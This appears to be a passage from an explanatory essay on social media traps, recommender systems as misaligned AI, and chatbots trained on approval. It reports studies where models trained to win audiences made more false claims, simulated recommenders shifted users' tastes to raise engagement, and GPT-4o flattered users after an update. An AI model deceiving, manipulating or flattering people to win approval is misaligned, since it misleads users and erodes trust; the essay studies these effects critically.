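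The amounts are less certain than the existence of the trap. As Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge, only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were over-represented. Students put the chance that the joint Instagram shutdown would happen at about 45%. Answers to different questions also don't match well. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, but 60% would pay for everyone to leave it for four weeks. Some may have wanted everyone to take a month off without wanting TikTok gone for good.

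This trap is among users, and it would exist with a single platform. It also gives a company a way to profit without improving its product, which is to make life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles so that their senders stand out. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, similarly describes research from UNSW Business School which argues that platforms don't need to addict people if leaving is worse than staying. (The article's figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok come from an early draft of the student study.)

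### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for a trade-off in language models between winning over an audience and being honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

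They tested each trained model against its untrained self, and used GPT-4o to check the writing for false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
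| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Five of the six became less truthful. One sales pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of the reported "at least 78".

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound bigger. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation fell. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures came from different training methods.

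El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined only by age, income and a few other demographic details. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also showed Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion carried over to people, at least for sales. The harmful side effects might be smaller with real audiences because, as El and Zou note, real readers can know that a claim is false and hold it against the writer.

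The experiment also can't separate the effects of competition from those of optimization. Both versions in each training pair came from the same model, so a seller with no rivals who trained on its customers' choices would get much the same result. Despite the paper's title, its finding is that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful.

### Courts and regulators

When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it did not similarly block training for sales or social media engagement. A company can set such a rule for its own customers, but only an outside authority can impose it on competitors.

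In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million in damages from Meta and YouTube. She said the design of their products had harmed her. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and the case went to appeal in July. A larger case against Meta went to trial in August.

The jury had to decide what happened to one plaintiff, and its verdict could be right even if most users came to no harm. The money is also trivial for Meta, whose revenue passed $130 billion in 2023. At that rate, the company takes in $6 million in less than half an hour. In the two-platform game, a penalty of that size leaves compulsive design the better choice. Altering the companies' calculations would take a great many such awards or a court order to change the design.

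In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the invented game, the maximum fine for a platform earning 70 would be 4.2, much less than the 20 it gained by breaking ranks, so the power to order changes may matter more than the fine.

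Rules like these could free platforms from their trap but leave users in theirs. A student who would pay to have TikTok gone from campus gains little from a version without autoplay if all their friends are still on it. In their policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues therefore argue most strongly for restricting features that play on the fear of being left out, even in markets where platforms compete.

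## Whether recommender systems are a case of misaligned AI

Courts and regulators treat a harmful feed as something a company chose to build, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), put much of the blame on the software itself. He argued that a recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing users' preferences to be more predictable than by just learning what users like, because it is easier to choose items for predictable users. He thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, and that a system maximizing clicks would therefore push users towards the extremes.

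Russell blamed this process for the resurgence of fascism and said it might end the European Union and NATO. He called it a "foretaste" of what would happen if people gave the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than themselves. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made much the same comparison in a 2023 talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", where they described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and said humanity had lost.

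### How a system could gain by changing people

An invented example illustrates the mechanism. The system shows the user one item in each of two rounds. A moderate item has a 0.5 chance of a click in either round. An extreme item has only a 0.3 chance at first, but it increases the user's taste for extreme items, so the next one has a 0.9 chance.

| Items shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Expected clicks |
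|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, then moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme, then extreme | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that maximizes clicks in the current round shows the moderate item, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that maximizes total clicks over both rounds shows the extreme item twice. Trial and error on enough users would lead it to this policy even without any concept of politics. However, it must give future clicks enough weight. If a click in the second round counts for a fraction *d* of a click now, the extreme item wins only when 0.3 + 0.9*d* is more than 0.5 + 0.5*d*, which means *d* must be above one half.

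What the system shows has changed the user's taste, which is called a preference shift. A company that counted clicks would record this change as an improvement.

Two teams have simulated recommender systems with artificial users whose tastes change in response to what they see. Because both teams assumed this effect, their simulations can't show whether real people's tastes change in the same way, but they can show when a system will exploit such changes.

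*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news site where readers grew more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and came back less often if they disliked the top article. The recommender was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that ran 20 copies at once and, after every ten steps, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with altered versions of the best. Readers' interests drifted faster and further with the outer loop than without it. The outer loop kept copies whose readers had become predictable because those copies scored well, even though none was trained to predict beyond the next click.

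This matters for real platforms because engineers also run an outer loop when they test several rankers on users for weeks and keep the one with the best metrics. The pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation, because Krueger and colleagues found in simpler tests that the problem grew with more copies and more frequent selection, and a company can compare only a limited number of rankers at a time. They also tried moving the copies between groups of users so that no copy would benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

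Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short and long horizons directly. (Russell was one of the team.) They measured engagement in the usual way, by the tastes users had at the time, and then scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with:

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by users' original tastes |
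|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty removed most of the problem, and the system with the penalty got only about 8% less engagement than the short-sighted one. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, though less than the far-sighted one did.

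In their set-up, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a far-sighted system would manipulate people. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

Outsiders can't tell how far ahead most platforms' recommender systems look, because the platforms don't publish enough. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described short horizons as traditional and long ones as a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. X's formula has a short horizon because it counts only predicted reactions to each post, but one of those reactions, following the post's author, can affect the user's feed for years.

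### Evidence from YouTube, Meta and X

Russell's claim was about real people and elections, so testing it requires evidence from real platforms. Studies of YouTube have found that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This fits viewers seeking out such channels better than recommendations gradually leading them there. Gauthier and colleagues likewise describe earlier research on YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people only views like their own. But a recommendation from a year earlier might have led a viewer to subscribe.

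During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. The political content these users saw changed a great deal, and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching ranking off was the wrong test. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also study the effect of switching ranking on.

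Switching ranking on moved some opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They did not change party or become more hostile to the other side. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect in either direction.

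The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's ranking gave more prominence to conservative posts and political activists, and much less to news organizations. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained a share of posts from conservative accounts nine percentage points higher than the feeds of users who had never switched. A person can therefore turn the ranking off and still see the accounts it introduced. If the same is true on Facebook, the Meta experiments removed ranking from people whose feeds it had already shaped.

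That explanation is plausible but not certain. Users had chosen their original feed, and people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from other users. The comparison for switching the algorithmic feed on also involved only about 1,200 people.

Even if recommender systems definitely changed people's opinions, that wouldn't establish Russell's mechanism. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for evidence of the mechanism and received very little. zdgroff doubted that current systems could detect the benefit of making someone more predictable, because that benefit would be tiny compared with the clicks gained by showing people what they already like. A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a system optimized for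 clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a result.

Suppose the extreme item in the two-round example had a 0.6 chance of a click from the start. A system optimizing only one round ahead would show it, and the user's taste would still change, but that change would have played no part in the system's choice. X's feed fits this simpler account. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the system selects posts for immediate reactions.

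Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it does not matter whether a system "intends" to radicalize anyone, since training will favour changing users if that raises the score. SamClarke is right about intentions, but the effect on the score may be too small for training to pick up. To find out, reallyeli proposed asking whether training would still produce a system that showed as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would.

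If a recommender system radicalizes people, the remedy depends on the cause. Engineers could shorten the system's planning horizon if it radicalizes people because it plans ahead, but that won't help if extreme posts simply get more clicks today. In that case, the company has to stop rewarding those clicks. The evidence so far favours the second explanation, which is also the simpler one.

### Misaligned with whom

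In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues considered three parties with whom a recommender could be misaligned: its users, its designers, and society as a whole.

Clickbait is a clear case of a recommender system misaligned with the company that runs it. Early recommenders maximized clicks and so rewarded catchy headlines with little behind them, which the companies did not want. Engineers first added measures that were harder to game, such as how long a reader stayed on the page. Later they had people label examples of clickbait and trained models to recognize it, which worked better. In most of the cases Stray and colleagues studied, the company likewise noticed a problem, found a way to measure it, and adjusted the ranking.

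The routine works, but it takes months or years for each problem and usually starts after the harm has spread. A fix can also create a new problem. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also tend to fix the problems that they and their friends notice.

Most complaints about the attention economy concern a different gap, between the interests of companies and those of users. The obvious objection to calling the software misaligned in these cases is that it does what its owner wants. If a company earns money from viewing time and its recommender increases viewing time, the software is working, and any complaint should be directed at the company. This objection seems right for much of what Harris described to the Senate.

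The reply is that companies may not be getting what they want either. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon asked why no company had already built a recommender that served users better, if doing so was valuable and easy. They concluded that the problem was too hard, and that no company would pay for research its rivals could also use. On this view, many companies would adopt a better recommender if someone showed them how to make one.

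An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender was puzzled by the post. The engineer pointed out that Netflix sells subscriptions, so it has a reason to give people what they are willing to pay for. And if more people cancelled when Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries they say they want, it would be unclear what they really wanted. Another reader suggested asking, as a minimal test, whether a user is better off because the recommender exists. That reader had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted.

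The post had also claimed that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four links it gave as evidence. Two were news articles, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about the effects of phones, which could just as easily be due to email. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't depend on it. Shah was unsure whether there was a major problem.

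The evidence has improved since then, but it supports a narrower claim. Experiments by Milli, Brady and their colleagues link ranking by engagement to angrier feeds, but not to lasting damage to people's minds or relationships.

The interests of users and society can also conflict, and a recommender that served its users perfectly would not resolve this. Stray and colleagues cite driving directions that give each driver a faster route but disturb residents by sending traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Similarly, someone may enjoy attacks on political opponents, and still endorse that enjoyment after a week's reflection, even though the attacks harm other people.

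### Where the likeness fails and where it holds

Russell supports his argument by citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about using a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". A recommender system doesn't fit that description. X reduced ragebait by changing a weight, and Meta replaced its ranking with a chronological feed for an experiment. A system that scores posts when someone opens an app doesn't make plans and can't resist being switched off. The AI that Russell fears would be capable enough to pursue its objective against the people who set it. "Humanity lost" is therefore too strong a description of the first contact, because people can still change these systems whenever their owners agree.

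Recommender systems resemble misaligned AI more closely in how the trouble starts. A company picks something measurable, a system pursues it across billions of decisions that nobody checks, and side effects that the measure leaves out are discovered only after release. Stray and colleagues add that even designers often can't say what values their metrics stand for. The company that controls the system may also lose money by turning it off. That obstacle is commercial, but people would be just as reluctant to turn off a more capable AI system that earned its owner a great deal.

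### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots are a closer parallel to misaligned AI than recommender systems are, because the same kind of model that flatters a user can also write code and act as an agent. In the best-documented failure of this kind, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

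OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update came to flatter users. In training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

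The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version of GPT-4o liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it because the users liked it. Within days OpenAI recognized the mistake and restored the old version. It first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

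The model's flattery went against OpenAI's own published guidelines, so the gap was between the system and the company that built it. The case also complicates the idea that platforms should simply ask people what they think. A thumbs-up is a stated judgement, which should be a better signal than a click, but it still led the model to flatter users because people gave their ratings in the moment.

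User comments collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) often describe flattery as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. OpenAI's quick reversal is evidence against that in this case, but flattery can be profitable without being deliberate. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, treats flattery as a predictable result of training on ratings that reward affirmation.

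The problem continued after GPT-4o. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"), describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models questions from people seeking advice. Human respondents approved of the asker's behaviour 39% of the time. On Lee's reading of the figures, the models did so 49 percentage points more often, but English-language reports say "49% more", which would be a much smaller gap. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

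Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. The experiments measured intentions and messages, so they may overstate the effect on how people treat a real friend. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests a similar pattern over a longer period. It compared an AI that supported users' views with an impartial one given the same instructions about tone.

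*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models flatter more when the user's message is emotional. The paper describes this as a system strategically adjusting its answers to sustain engagement. This is the same leap Russell made about feeds, because a model could learn this behavior from raters who like sympathetic answers to upset people, even if the effect on later use played no part in its training.

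However, the incentive that Russell described is easier to see in chatbots than in feeds. Cheng's participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tested two versions of a chatbot and kept the one people returned to more would tend to pick the more flattering one, even if each version had learned only to please the user in the current conversation. The product team's choice between versions would then serve as Krueger's outer loop.
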